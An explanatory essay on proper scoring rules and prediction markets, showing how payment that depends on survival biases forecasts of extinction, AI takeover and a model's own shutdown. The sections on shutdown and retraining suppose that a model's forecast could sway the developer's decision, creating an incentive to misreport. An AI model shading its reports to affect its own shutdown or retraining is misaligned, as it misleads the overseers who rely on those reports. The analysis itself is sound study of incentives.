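# Scoring forecasts of events that the scorer may not survive: extinction, AI takeover and a model's own shutdown

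## How forecasts are scored, and what the scoring takes for granted

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that states how likely an event is. Meteorologists, intelligence analysts, traders and, more recently, language models make such forecasts, which are usually graded or paid for by applying a formula once the outcome is known. This method works badly for a few very important questions: whether humanity will go extinct, whether AI systems will take control away from humans, and whether a developer will shut down or retrain the model making the forecast. In these cases, one possible outcome may remove the forecaster, whoever was going to pay, or any use for the money. A forecaster who cares about the payment then has a reason to misreport their belief. The proposed remedies all try to repair this standard method. They include disregarding betting prices on extinction, paying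 forecasters in advance, scoring them on nearer events or against one another, and redesigning the reward used to train a model.

### Proper scoring rules

A forecaster might be asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether inflation will exceed 4% in March. Resolution is when somebody establishes the answer and fixes the scores. The scorer, which may be a market, a tournament organiser or the process that trains a model, observes the outcome and applies the scoring formula. The formula is a *proper* scoring rule if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a worse expected score.

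Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology. Brier looked in 1950 for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and proposed a quadratic one. Good's logarithmic rule followed in 1952, and in 1956 John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, gave the first clear statement of the general property. Write r for the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then:

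- Brier penalty: (r − y)². Lower is better.
- Logarithmic score: ln r if the event happens, ln(1 − r) if it does not. Higher is better.

The forecasting website Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic rule. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who assigned 100% to what happened gets a log score of 0, and one who assigned 0% to it gets minus infinity.

Now suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is 30% and is wondering what to report. She expects a Brier penalty of (1 − r)² with probability 0.3 and of r² with probability 0.7, which comes to

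0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r² = (r − 0.3)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero only at r = 0.3, so 30% is the best report. The remaining 0.21 comes from the event's uncertainty, and no report can remove it. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is 0.3 ln r + 0.7 ln(1 − r). Its slope, 0.3/r − 0.7/(1 − r), is positive below r = 0.3 and negative above it, so the score is again best at 30%.

| Report, given a belief of 30% | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute penalty |
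|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.37 | −0.950 | 0.58 |

The last column shows the absolute penalty, which is the distance between r and y. It is included as a warning, because a forecaster who believes 30% minimizes their expected penalty by reporting 0%. The absolute penalty looks as natural as the other two, and the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists it beside them.

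Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes, but that probability may still be inaccurate. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap (the evidence she found supports a different probability from the one that all the available evidence supports) and a reporting gap (she states a different probability from the one her own evidence supports). Someone who reasons soundly from the wrong articles to 30%, and reports 30%, has no reporting gap but may still be far off. Questions about extinction raise both problems, and fixing one does not necessarily reduce the other.

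### Prices as probabilities

A prediction market produces a probability through trading. The standard contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose it trades at 30 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects each contract to pay 40 cents on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 20% sells, which pushes it down. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, interpret the price in the usual way, with $0.30 meaning a forecast of 30%. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, put trading on the prediction markets it oversees at more than $25 billion in 2025 (*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026).

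The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that the price at which buyers and sellers balance need not be anybody's probability. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) answers him with a model in which traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that an extra dollar matters less the richer one is. A trader with wealth w and belief q who faces a price π buys w(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts, or sells if the figure is negative. Demand is linear in belief, so if beliefs are unrelated to wealth, purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is an average weighted by wealth. Other attitudes to risk move the price away from the average, usually by little. Manski's own case is the extreme one, in which risk-neutral traders stake everything they have and a price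 of 33 cents marks the 67th percentile of beliefs. The model also assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices far from resolution tend to be closer to 50% than the actual frequencies are. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponded to a probability of roughly 83%. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that prices on sports contracts were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life and much less so near its end. These errors are tolerable for most purposes. However, Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, and could include only contracts with a definite outcome. Both limits exclude a 1% forecast of human extinction.

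Scoring rules can also be used to run markets. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson, each participant replaces the current forecast with a new one and receives the difference between the two forecasts' scores once the outcome is known. Wang and Pfeiffer explain that for every strictly proper scoring rule there is an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade, which gives traders the same payoffs. Such a market therefore depends on the same assumptions as the scoring rule.

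### A score as a training reward

Developers can use the same formulas to train a language model. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events that had already resolved, showing it only material from before each question's cutoff date. The model wrote eight separate answers to each question, each ending in a probability. A program scored the answers against the outcome, subtracted the group's average from each score, and adjusted the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. With the Brier rule as the score, the average penalty on 965 new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. The researchers dropped any question they could not resolve unambiguously, which is sensible with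 news stories but means that the model learned only from outcomes somebody could observe.

### Four assumptions

The proof for a belief of 30% weighted the two outcomes by 0.3 and 0.7 alone. That is valid only under certain conditions, which nobody needs to think about on most questions.

Scoring a forecast requires someone to see the outcome. The observation probability is the chance, given a particular outcome, that somebody sees it and the score takes effect. If this probability is the same for every outcome, honest forecasts still score best. For example, if one question in ten goes ungraded whatever its answer, every report's expected score shrinks by a tenth, and a forecaster who believes 30% still does best by reporting 30%. If one answer goes ungraded more often than the other, a different report can score better than the honest one.

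The source of a forecaster's reward must still exist when the question resolves. A contract depends on the exchange that promised to pay it, a prize depends on its organiser, and a training reward depends on a training process that is still running. This requirement is seldom tested in ordinary markets. Of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data that had passed their closing date, 98.6% had resolved with a definite yes or no.

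A given payment must be worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) studies experts who have other stakes in the event and for whom the value of an extra dollar depends on how much they already have. Under a scoring rule, such an expert's best report can differ from her belief. Without the other stakes, the two can still differ, but the gap disappears as the payments become small.

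This assumption can fail without any catastrophe. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a highly ranked forecaster on a Foretell question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He might earn points soon if the answer was yes, but a no would take about five years, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Sempere and Lawsen also found a similar fault in the scoring formula of another platform, Good Judgment Open, which averaged the Brier penalty over the time a question stayed open. An early forecast therefore counted in full if the event came quickly and hardly at all if it never came. In their example, a forecaster who sees a 10% chance that something will happen within two weeks, on a question that otherwise runs for a year, gets her best expected score by opening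 with 74%. A similar problem can arise in training. Ye and colleagues proved that dividing rewards by their spread, a common step, can weight outcomes unequally and so bias the probability that a model learns to report.

The last assumption is that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of Ebola, where different forecasts may prompt different responses and so lead to different numbers of deaths. A prediction that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called a performative prediction. A scoring rule that is proper for a forecaster with no influence on the outcome may not be proper for one who can change it.

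### Four cases

| Event | Someone sees the outcome | The payer still exists | The payment is worth as much | The forecast leaves the event alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | No | No | Not if warnings prompt action |
| AI takeover with human survivors | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not | Not if warnings prompt action |
| A model's shutdown | Yes | Not if its training stops | No, if no update reaches it | Not if the developer acts on the answer |
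| A model's retraining | Yes | Yes | Depends on the retraining | Not if the developer acts on the answer |

Extinction is the clearest case. The Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) is due to resolve on 2 January 2100. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had taken part, and their combined forecast was 1%. They can gain or lose points only if the question resolves "no", which pulls the best-scoring answer towards zero.

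After an AI takeover that leaves humans alive, people would know what had happened, but winning bettors might not get paid. Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, describes a bet he made with Hanson on whether the first machines to dominate humans would derive from emulations of human brains. The stake is whatever 3,000 dollars in index funds will have become by then, and the bet is void if its terms no longer make sense. Fox worries that both the bettors and the currency may have vanished or changed beyond recognition. He has the same worry about an extreme utopia, where winnings might mean as little as they would in a ruined world. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* is slightly less pessimistic about catastrophes that leave survivors, saying that markets would probably collapse but might not. A bettor who agrees should count a payout after a takeover as worth something, though less than the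 same sum in an ordinary year.

A model's shutdown removes the forecaster but leaves the people who could score its forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, a system in which a model answers questions that are still open and receives its reward after they resolve. Suppose one question is whether the developer will permanently shut the model down within a year. If the answer is "no", the training process uses the score to adjust the model's weights. If the answer is "yes", staff can still compute the score, but the training process that would have applied it has stopped. Unless someone keeps the weights and runs the update later, or uses the question to train a successor, no model learns from the "yes". Training on past events, as Turtel and colleagues did, doesn't help much here, because a model still in training has never been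 permanently shut down, so every past question about its own shutdown has the answer "no".

After retraining, someone can still observe the outcome and deliver the score, but the model that receives it has different weights from the one that made the forecast. If the adjustment is light, the lesson may carry over almost intact. If the developer instead goes back to an earlier saved copy of the weights, what the model has learned since is lost, and any later score acts on a model that never made the forecast. The larger worry is the fourth assumption, because a developer deciding whether to retrain a model or shut it down may well ask the model what it expects and act on the answer. The answer then has some influence over whether the model's score ever takes effect.

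## How payment that depends on survival changes the best report

When a score is more likely to take effect after one outcome than after the other, simple algebra shows how far the best report moves away from the forecaster's belief. This result assumes only that the forecaster wants the best expected score and can't influence the event or whether anyone scores her, so people who disagree about the value of extinction forecasts can still accept it.

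### The best report

Let p be the forecaster's probability for the event. The score takes effect with probability a if the event happens and with probability b if it doesn't, so a and b are the two observation probabilities. If the score never takes effect, she gets nothing, or at least nothing that depends on what she reported. Write S(r, 1) for the score that a report r earns if the event happens, and S(r, 0) for the score it earns otherwise. Her expected score is

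pa·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)b·S(r, 0).

The weights pa and (1 − p)b generally add up to less than 1. Dividing each by their sum turns them into q and 1 − q, where

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Her expected score is therefore a fixed positive number times the sum q·S(r, 1) + (1 − q)·S(r, 0). That sum is the expected score of someone who believes q and whose forecasts always count. Under any proper scoring rule, including the Brier and logarithmic rules, that person does best by reporting q, so our forecaster does too, even though she believes p. By Bayes' theorem, q is the probability of the event given that the score takes effect. If scores take effect only when people survive to apply them, q is the survival-conditional probability.

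Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover (p), and that she has a 10% chance of being scored if it happens (a) and a 95% chance if it doesn't (b). Then pa is 0.02 and (1 − p)b is 0.76, so her best report is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. Under the Brier rule, her expected penalty is 0.043 if she reports 20%, 0.0195 if she reports 2.6% and 0.020 if she reports 0%. The last two penalties are so close that the Brier rule gives her little reason to distinguish a small chance from none. The logarithmic rule does give her a reason, because she risks an infinite penalty if she reports 0%.

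If a is zero, as with human extinction, the best report q is zero for any belief short of certainty, whether the forecaster believes the probability is 1% or 90%.

The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. She should report her true odds multiplied by a/b, so the two observation probabilities affect her report only through their ratio.

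| Belief | Best report if a/b = 1/2 | If a/b = 1/10 | If a/b = 1/100 | If a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% | 0% |

A reader who knew the ratio could infer the forecaster's 20% belief from her 2.6% report, provided she had shaded it in exactly this way. But the inferred belief is sensitive to the ratio. If the reader thought the chance of scoring after a takeover was 5% rather than 10%, he would infer a belief of 33%, and if he thought it was 20%, he would infer 11%. When a is zero, he can't infer the belief from the report at all.

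The formula is the yes-or-no case of a theorem that Gneiting and Ranjan published in 2011. If a score is weighted by outcome, a forecaster does best by multiplying her probability for each outcome by that outcome's weight, then rescaling so that the total is 1. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use the theorem to explain why the public often misjudges forecasters. Newspapers tend to examine forecasts after a financial crash or an earthquake and ignore them when nothing happens, so a is high and b is low, the reverse of the extinction case. With a at 95% and b at 10%, somebody who believes the probability is 20% does best by announcing 70%.

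Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations to show how badly scoring only some outcomes can mislead. One forecaster knew the average of the distribution each observation came from. Another, the "extremist", knew it too but always added 2.5 to it. Over all the observations, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. When the researchers kept only the observations above 1.64, roughly the top 5%, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist scored better. Extinction instead removes the cases where disaster struck, so the forecaster who always dismisses the danger will have the better record.

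### Repairing the score by weighting

If a and b are known, the organiser can undo the distortion by dividing the score by a when the event happens and by b when it doesn't. The forecaster then expects

pa·S(r, 1)/a + (1 − p)b·S(r, 0)/b = p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0),

which is the ordinary expected score, and honesty is again her best policy. In the takeover example, the organiser would multiply the score by 10 after a takeover and by about 1.05 otherwise. This makes up for the lower chance of payment with a larger payment. It does nothing to make her belief more accurate.

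The forecaster's best report depends on her own estimate of a, the chance of payment after the event. Suppose she believes a takeover has a 20% chance of happening. If the organiser sets the weights for a = 10% but she thinks a is 5%, the takeover outcome gets half the weight it needs, and her best report is 11%. When a is very small, the prize may also be too large to fund. If a is one in a million, the prize for that outcome has to be a million times larger, and the organiser must be able to pay it in a world where hardly anyone gets paid. If a = 0, no prize is large enough, because its expected value is always zero.

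Medical statisticians routinely make this kind of correction. Suppose a doctor forecasts whether patients will survive five years, and some leave the study early. Statisticians call these patients *censored*, because the records show only that they were alive when last seen. The study can record a death in the first year if the patient stays until then, but it can record a five-year survival only if the patient stays all five years. Deaths are therefore more likely to be recorded than survivals, even if leaving has nothing to do with health. If the chance of recording is 90% for a death and 50% for a survival, and the study ignores the missing patients, a doctor who believes there is a 20% chance of death does best by reporting 31%.

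The weighted Brier score in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019), which builds on 1999 work by Graf and colleagues, corrects for this. It divides the penalty for each recorded death by the chance that the patient was still in the study just before the death, and the penalty for each recorded survival by the chance of still being in the study at five years. The expected score is then the same as if nobody had left. The proof requires these chances to be above zero.

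Researchers usually have to estimate the chances from when other patients left. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) warns that the standard estimate is reliable only if leaving is independent of dying. When the sickest patients tend to drop out first (dependent censoring), the weights can be wrong, and collecting more data doesn't fix them. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) finds that the weighted scores are generally improper even when leaving depends only on recorded characteristics, such as age, and describes a simulation in which a wrong survival forecast got a better Brier score than the true one.

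Extinction is the most extreme case of dependent censoring, because the event itself destroys the record. A hospital can trace some of the patients who left and learn how they differ from those who stayed, but there is no similar sample of extinctions from which to estimate a. For a takeover with human survivors, a may well be above zero, but any value is still a guess because nobody has observed such a takeover.

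When observation stops at a fixed time, a score can still be useful without weights. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) shows that a Brier score adapted to such data works normally for any horizon before that time and is "vacuous beyond it", so a forecaster's claims about the later period can't affect her score. Two of the scores that Lerch and colleagues review have a similar problem on a yes-or-no question about extinction. Both are versions of the logarithmic score that remain proper while emphasising chosen outcomes. Suppose they emphasise only survival, the one outcome anyone can observe. The *conditional likelihood* score grades only how the forecast divides probability among the emphasised outcomes. Here there is just one, so every forecaster gets the same score. The *censored likelihood* score also grades the total probability given to all other outcomes.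 With only two possible outcomes, this makes it the ordinary logarithmic score, which somebody would have to apply after extinction.

Decision markets have a similar problem. Experts forecast the results of several possible actions, a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one, and nobody observes the results of the others. According to *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), if the decision rule gives an action no chance of being chosen, forecasts about that action can't affect the expert's expected score. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the usual solution, which is to choose at random, with some chance for every action. The decision maker must then sometimes take an action that is forecast to be worse. A company choosing between two products could accept that, but randomising doesn't solve the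 problem for human extinction, because no organiser would be left to pay out.

### The price of a bet that extinction cancels

The same distortion appears in market prices, including the prices of contracts that never mention extinction. Consider a contract that pays $1 if a fair die lands on 4, 5 or 6, with the condition that a roll of 1 cancels all bets and returns the stakes. A trader who pays c has a one-half chance of receiving $1, a one-sixth chance of getting c back, and a one-third chance of losing it. She breaks even when

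c = 1/2 + c/6,

which gives c = $0.60, although the chance of rolling 4, 5 or 6 is only 50%. Five rolls leave the bet standing, and three of them win. The best-report formula gives the same answer with a = 1 and b = 2/3. Adding an unrelated 10% chance that something else cancels the bet makes no difference, because it lowers a and b in the same proportion.

Now let extinction take the place of the roll of 1. For any event E and any extinction X that would strike before the payout, the break-even price is

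P(E | survival) = P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X)).

Here P(X) is the overall chance of extinction before the payout, and P(X | E) is the chance if E happens. The break-even price is therefore the probability of E given survival. The statistician Bruno de Finetti used called-off bets of this kind to define conditional probability. An exchange that lists a contract on E without mentioning extinction is in effect offering such a bet.

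Suppose traders think there is a 10% chance of extinction before the payout, but only 5% if governments sign a strict treaty on dangerous research. The price they should be willing to pay for a contract on the treaty is its probability multiplied by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. If they think the treaty has a 67% chance, they should be willing to pay about 71 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it is signed. Anyone who reads that price as a 71% chance is overestimating the treaty's chances.

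Events that make extinction more likely are underpriced. Suppose traders put the chance of a nuclear war at 5%, think it would have a 20% chance of killing everyone before the payout, and see no other extinction risk. Their break-even price is 0.05 × 0.80/0.99, or about 4 cents. For a contract on extinction itself, P(X | E) is 1, so the price is zero. Prices can be too low by much more than they can be too high, because the factor multiplying the event's probability can fall to zero but can't exceed 1/(1 − P(X)). With a 3% chance of extinction before the payout, no contract can be overpriced by more than about 3%.

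The effect on ordinary questions in present markets is therefore likely to be small. Many of the longest contracts on the large exchanges pay out within a year, and few traders expect extinction that soon. Suppose a trader puts the risk at 3% for the year but at only 0.2% if China invades Taiwan, because an invasion would cut off most of the world's advanced chips and slow AI development. The value of a contract on an invasion would then rise from 9 cents to less than 9.3 cents. The mispricing that Le found in political contracts is far larger. The direction of the effect can also be unclear. A new AI safety law may be a sign of a cautious government, which lowers the risk, or of a dangerous race between developers, which raises it. The effect would matter more for contracts lasting decades, or if traders came to see extinction as a serious possibility within a year or two.

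P(X) includes only extinctions that happen before the payout. Suppose a contract pays on 31 December if a laboratory approves an experiment, which would take place three weeks later. The chance of approval is 50%, and the experiment, if approved, has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The correct price is 50 cents, because the contract pays before the experiment takes place. Including the experiment's risk in P(X) would wrongly give 47 cents. For the same reason, a safety law that lowers the risk later on has no effect on the price of a contract that pays when the law passes. Such a contract can be overpriced only if the law's passage is a sign that the risk before the payout is already lower.

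The assumption that a cancelled bet returns the stake doesn't fit extinction very well. Traders pay when they buy, so a trader who would have enjoyed spending the money before extinction loses that enjoyment. If she counts this as a full loss, the contract on 4, 5 or 6 is worth 50 cents to her and the opposite contract about 33 cents. Together they are worth only 83 cents, although one of them will pay $1 if the bet stands. The missing 17 cents is the cost of tying up money until a date she may not reach. A bond carries the same cost. The ratio of the two values is still 60 to 40, so the relative price is distorted as before. The original calculation holds if she can borrow the stake and repay it after the payout date, and the lender doesn't charge for the risk of extinction, because extinction then cancels her debt along with her bet.

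An individual trader may also die even if humanity survives. A commenter on Fox's post points out that for the person making it, a bet on extinction before 2040 is a bet on extinction or her own death before 2040. If her risk of death is unrelated to the event, it lowers a and b equally and leaves her best price unchanged. It changes her best price if the event could kill her, as with a contract on a pandemic that kills half the population. A trader who gives such a pandemic a 10% chance, expects to share the average risk, and doesn't care what her heirs would collect should pay about 5 cents.

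### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome

The distortion can appear even if everyone survives and the exchange pays promptly. A nuclear war that spared a trader might leave the dollars she had won almost worthless. If she thinks war has a 10% chance and would destroy 70% of the dollar's value, a $1 contract on it is worth about 3.2 cents to her. In the formula, a and b now stand for the chance of payment in each outcome multiplied by what the payment is worth in that outcome. Economists call this *state-dependent utility* and were discussing it long before there were markets on AI.

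The statistician Leonard Savage had shown in 1954 how to work out a person's probabilities from her choices between bets, provided the choices satisfy certain axioms. The game theorist Robert Aumann sent him a counterexample, since published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). A Mr Smith's wife must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and somebody tries to learn what he thinks of her chances from the bets he is willing to make. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops the example in several ways. In the following three versions, Mr Smith believes that each outcome has a 50% chance:

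- If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he will never give up anything to win money in that case. Savage's method finds that he gives her death a probability of zero.
- If he would enjoy money half as much, he bets like someone who thinks her death has a probability of one third.
- If her death would make him more cautious with money, no single probability fits. With a $100 prize he would rather bet on some event with a 10% chance that includes her survival than on her death. With a $9 prize he prefers to bet on her death.

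Only the third Mr Smith violates Savage's axioms, so the first two men's bets are not evidence that the method has failed. The first Mr Smith corresponds to a = 0 in the best-report formula and the second to a = b/2.

The first two versions rest on a general result: bets alone can't separate a person's probability for an outcome from the value she places on money in that outcome. Her choices between bets depend only on the product of the two. They therefore stay the same if we multiply her probability for each outcome by any positive number, divide the value of money in that outcome by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Baccelli concludes that the only safe inference from bets is that someone who cares which bet she holds on an event gives that event a probability above zero. The converse fails, because a trader who won't pay anything for a contract on extinction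 may think extinction impossible or may have no use for the winnings.

Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, suggest a way to pick one set of probabilities anyway. They rescale the value of money so that the first extra dollar is worth the same in every outcome. The resulting probabilities correctly predict whether a cautious investor will buy a small amount of a risky asset, which is what many economic theorems need. The best-report formula gives the same probabilities when a and b are the values of an extra dollar. Karni and Schmeidler accept that these probabilities need not match the investor's beliefs, and that they can change as she becomes richer or poorer.

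In his reply to Aumann, Savage proposed including the outcome of the operation in the description of each prize. Mr Smith then wins either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and he may value the two differently without violating any axiom. Baccelli objects that the method requires Mr Smith's preferences over impossible bets, including one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" after the operation has failed. The method would also rule out, by definition, every case in which the value of money depends on the outcome.

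Making the payments very small doesn't help either. De Finetti had argued that an expert's attitude to risk hardly matters when the stakes are small enough, but Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that her fortune apart from the forecast payments must also be independent of the event. Suppose an economist thinks a depression has a 20% chance and expects it to reduce her savings from $100,000 to $25,000. With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what she has, so a dollar is worth four times as much to her in the depression. Her best report is then 50%, even if the payments are only pennies. An expert therefore tends to overstate the chance of a disaster that would leave her poor but able to buy things, and understates the chance of one that would leave nothing to buy.

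Kadane and Winkler returned to the problem in 1988, in an analysis that Kadane and colleagues reprint. They compared scoring rules with two other ways of eliciting a probability, promissory notes and lotteries. In a lottery method, the expert considers a bet that pays a prize if the event happens, and states what known chance of winning the same prize would be equally attractive to her. They proved that lotteries elicit the true belief of an expert with no other stake in the event, even if she dislikes risk, which scoring rules don't guarantee. If she has other stakes, all three methods can fail to elicit her true belief. The lottery can fail because the known chance can pay out whether or not the event happens, while the bet pays only if it does. If the prize is worth a to her when the event happens and b when it doesn't, the chance she names is again pa/(pa + (1 − p)b).

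Separating belief from value takes evidence beyond the bets. Baccelli favours another method, from Karni and Schmeidler, which asks people to choose between imaginary lotteries whose prizes combine an outcome with a sum of money. For example, Mr Smith might choose between a 50% chance of "$100 and the operation has failed" and a 50% chance of "$20 and the operation has succeeded". The lotteries state all the probabilities, so his answers reflect only how much he values money in each case. Dividing that value out of his actual bets leaves his belief. This is the same correction as weighting a score, but the weights come from an interview. The method relies on what he says he would choose, since nobody can offer him these lotteries. For the husband who would enjoy money half as much, it recovers the true 50%. If money would mean nothing to him after his wife's death, the method can show that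 this is why he won't bet on her death, but it can't recover the probability he gives it.

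## The case for ignoring prices on extinction, and the reply that people forecast honestly without pay

One response to these distortions is to ignore betting prices on extinction. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the simplest argument for this, which is that a "yes" bet can never win. Stuart Armstrong, who writes about existential risks (threats of extinction or comparably permanent disasters), thinks there is a deeper problem. He argues in *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* that markets gain very little information about such risks. His argument would still apply if some exchanges survived to pay the winners.

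### Why quiet years reward optimists

Armstrong's main worry is that people are irrational about these risks and the market does little to correct them. Someone who greatly overestimates a risk and bets accordingly gradually loses all her money, but someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the catastrophe happens, and perhaps not even then, because the exchange may not honour the bets. Investors can learn more about financial crashes than about these risks, because crashes are far more common and easier to understand.

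The model of traders with logarithmic utility, in which the price is the average belief weighted by wealth, shows how this could happen. If a trader believes the annual probability of a catastrophe is q and the price is π, her bets multiply her wealth by (1 − q)/(1 − π) in a quiet year and by q/π in a year with a catastrophe. Suppose two equally rich traders bet every year on a catastrophe that the exchange would survive. One correctly believes that the annual risk is 1%, and the other believes it is 0.1%. The price starts at 0.55%. After fifty quiet years, the trader who is right has only 39% of the money, and the price has fallen to 0.45%. The chance of fifty quiet years is about 61%, so the price will probably become less accurate over the half-century. A catastrophe would then raise her share to 86% and move the price back toward 1%, but extinction would prevent this correction.

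A quiet year is some evidence that the risk is low, so it is reasonable for the market to reward optimists after one. A trader who believed the annual risk was 10% would deserve to lose, since at that rate the chance of fifty quiet years is only about 0.5%. But telling a 1% annual risk from a 0.1% one this way would take too long to be useful. Traders on both sides bet honestly, so a better incentive to be honest would not make the market more accurate. Armstrong suggests betting on near misses instead, because they happen often enough to correct estimates that are too high or too low.

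Leaderboards have the same problem even without money. Suppose a website asks every January whether humanity will go extinct that year. One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 10%. After twenty years, their total logarithmic scores are 0 and −2.1. The first forecaster is ahead whether the annual risk was 10% or one in a million, because anybody reading the leaderboard has survived all twenty years. If the risk was 10%, humanity had only a 12% chance of surviving that long. Someone who used this leaderboard to choose an expert on extinction would always choose whoever gave the lowest probabilities.

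### Honesty when the points are nearly worthless

Metaculus doesn't take bets. Its forecasters earn points, medals and a track record. When a question, such as one about extinction, gives them a reason to misreport, Metaculus has said it encourages them to predict what they really believe. This request doesn't change the scoring formula, so it affects only forecasters who care more about honesty than about the points they would gain by misreporting. That may include nearly all forecasters on the questions that take longest to resolve.

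One commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted half-joking advice from the Metaculus question on extinction before 2100, which was to enter the lowest possible probability to get the most points. Another commenter replied that the points were worth too little to tempt anyone. They matter only if Metaculus still exists in 2100 and the forecaster is alive and still interested. A rough estimate in the same discussion put these chances at 6%, 1% and 15%, or about 1 in 10,000 for all three. Even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh such a small expected reward.

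A simple model shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a forecaster believes p and reports r, and only survivors can apply the Brier penalty. Let k be how much she cares about that penalty, after allowing for the chance that it will no longer matter to her. Let h be how much she dislikes misstating her belief. She minimises

k(1 − p)r² + h(r − p)²,

so her best report is

r = p / (1 + (1 − p)k/h).

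| Belief | Best report if k/h = 1/10,000 | If k/h = 1 | If k/h = 10 | If k/h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 8.3% | 1% |

If she cares equally about honesty and about points she could collect today, the wait until 2100 reduces k/h to about 1/10,000, and she reports almost exactly what she believes. The commenter who made this argument conceded that the temptation may be stronger on questions with shorter horizons. For example, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) has a resolution date of 1 January 2036. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) If humanity survives until then, most of the forecasters and probably Metaculus will too. With k/h near 1, a forecaster who believes the probability is small would report about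 half of it.

Weak incentives may give forecasters little reason either to misreport or to do research, so an honest forecast may still be a guess. Experiments could test whether payment would make such forecasts more accurate.

People do answer questions that can never earn them points. One Metaculus question, linked from the page for jzima's question on extinction, is about when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. By November 2025, 71 people had submitted forecasts, with a median date of July 2046, even though nobody could be there to score them. They evidently had some reason other than points to take part.

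Reputation is one possible reason to forecast honestly without pay, and it rewards forecasters now. But readers can't check a forecast of extinction, so they judge it by the forecaster's record on other questions or by whether it sounds reasonable. Judging by what sounds reasonable rewards forecasters for agreeing with their audience. A forecast of 30% might impress one group of colleagues and embarrass the forecaster in front of another.

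Caring about the outcome doesn't guarantee an honest forecast either. Someone who wants governments to reduce the risk has a reason to give them an accurate number, but if she thinks they are complacent, she also has a reason to exaggerate it. Someone who fears panic or heavy-handed regulation has a reason to understate it.

This leaves social pressure. The commenter who dismissed the value of the points proposed treating point-chasing on socially important questions as defection, which people should feel bad about. The commenter was also unsure whether to discuss the problem publicly. A warning helps readers interpret the forecasts, but it also tells forecasters about the strategy, and those who think everyone else is using it may stop being honest themselves.

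### Play money and loans

Manifold users trade in a play currency called mana. Dillard's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders. If these traders had cared only about how much mana they would hold at resolution, none would have paid anything for "yes", so the price must reflect something else.

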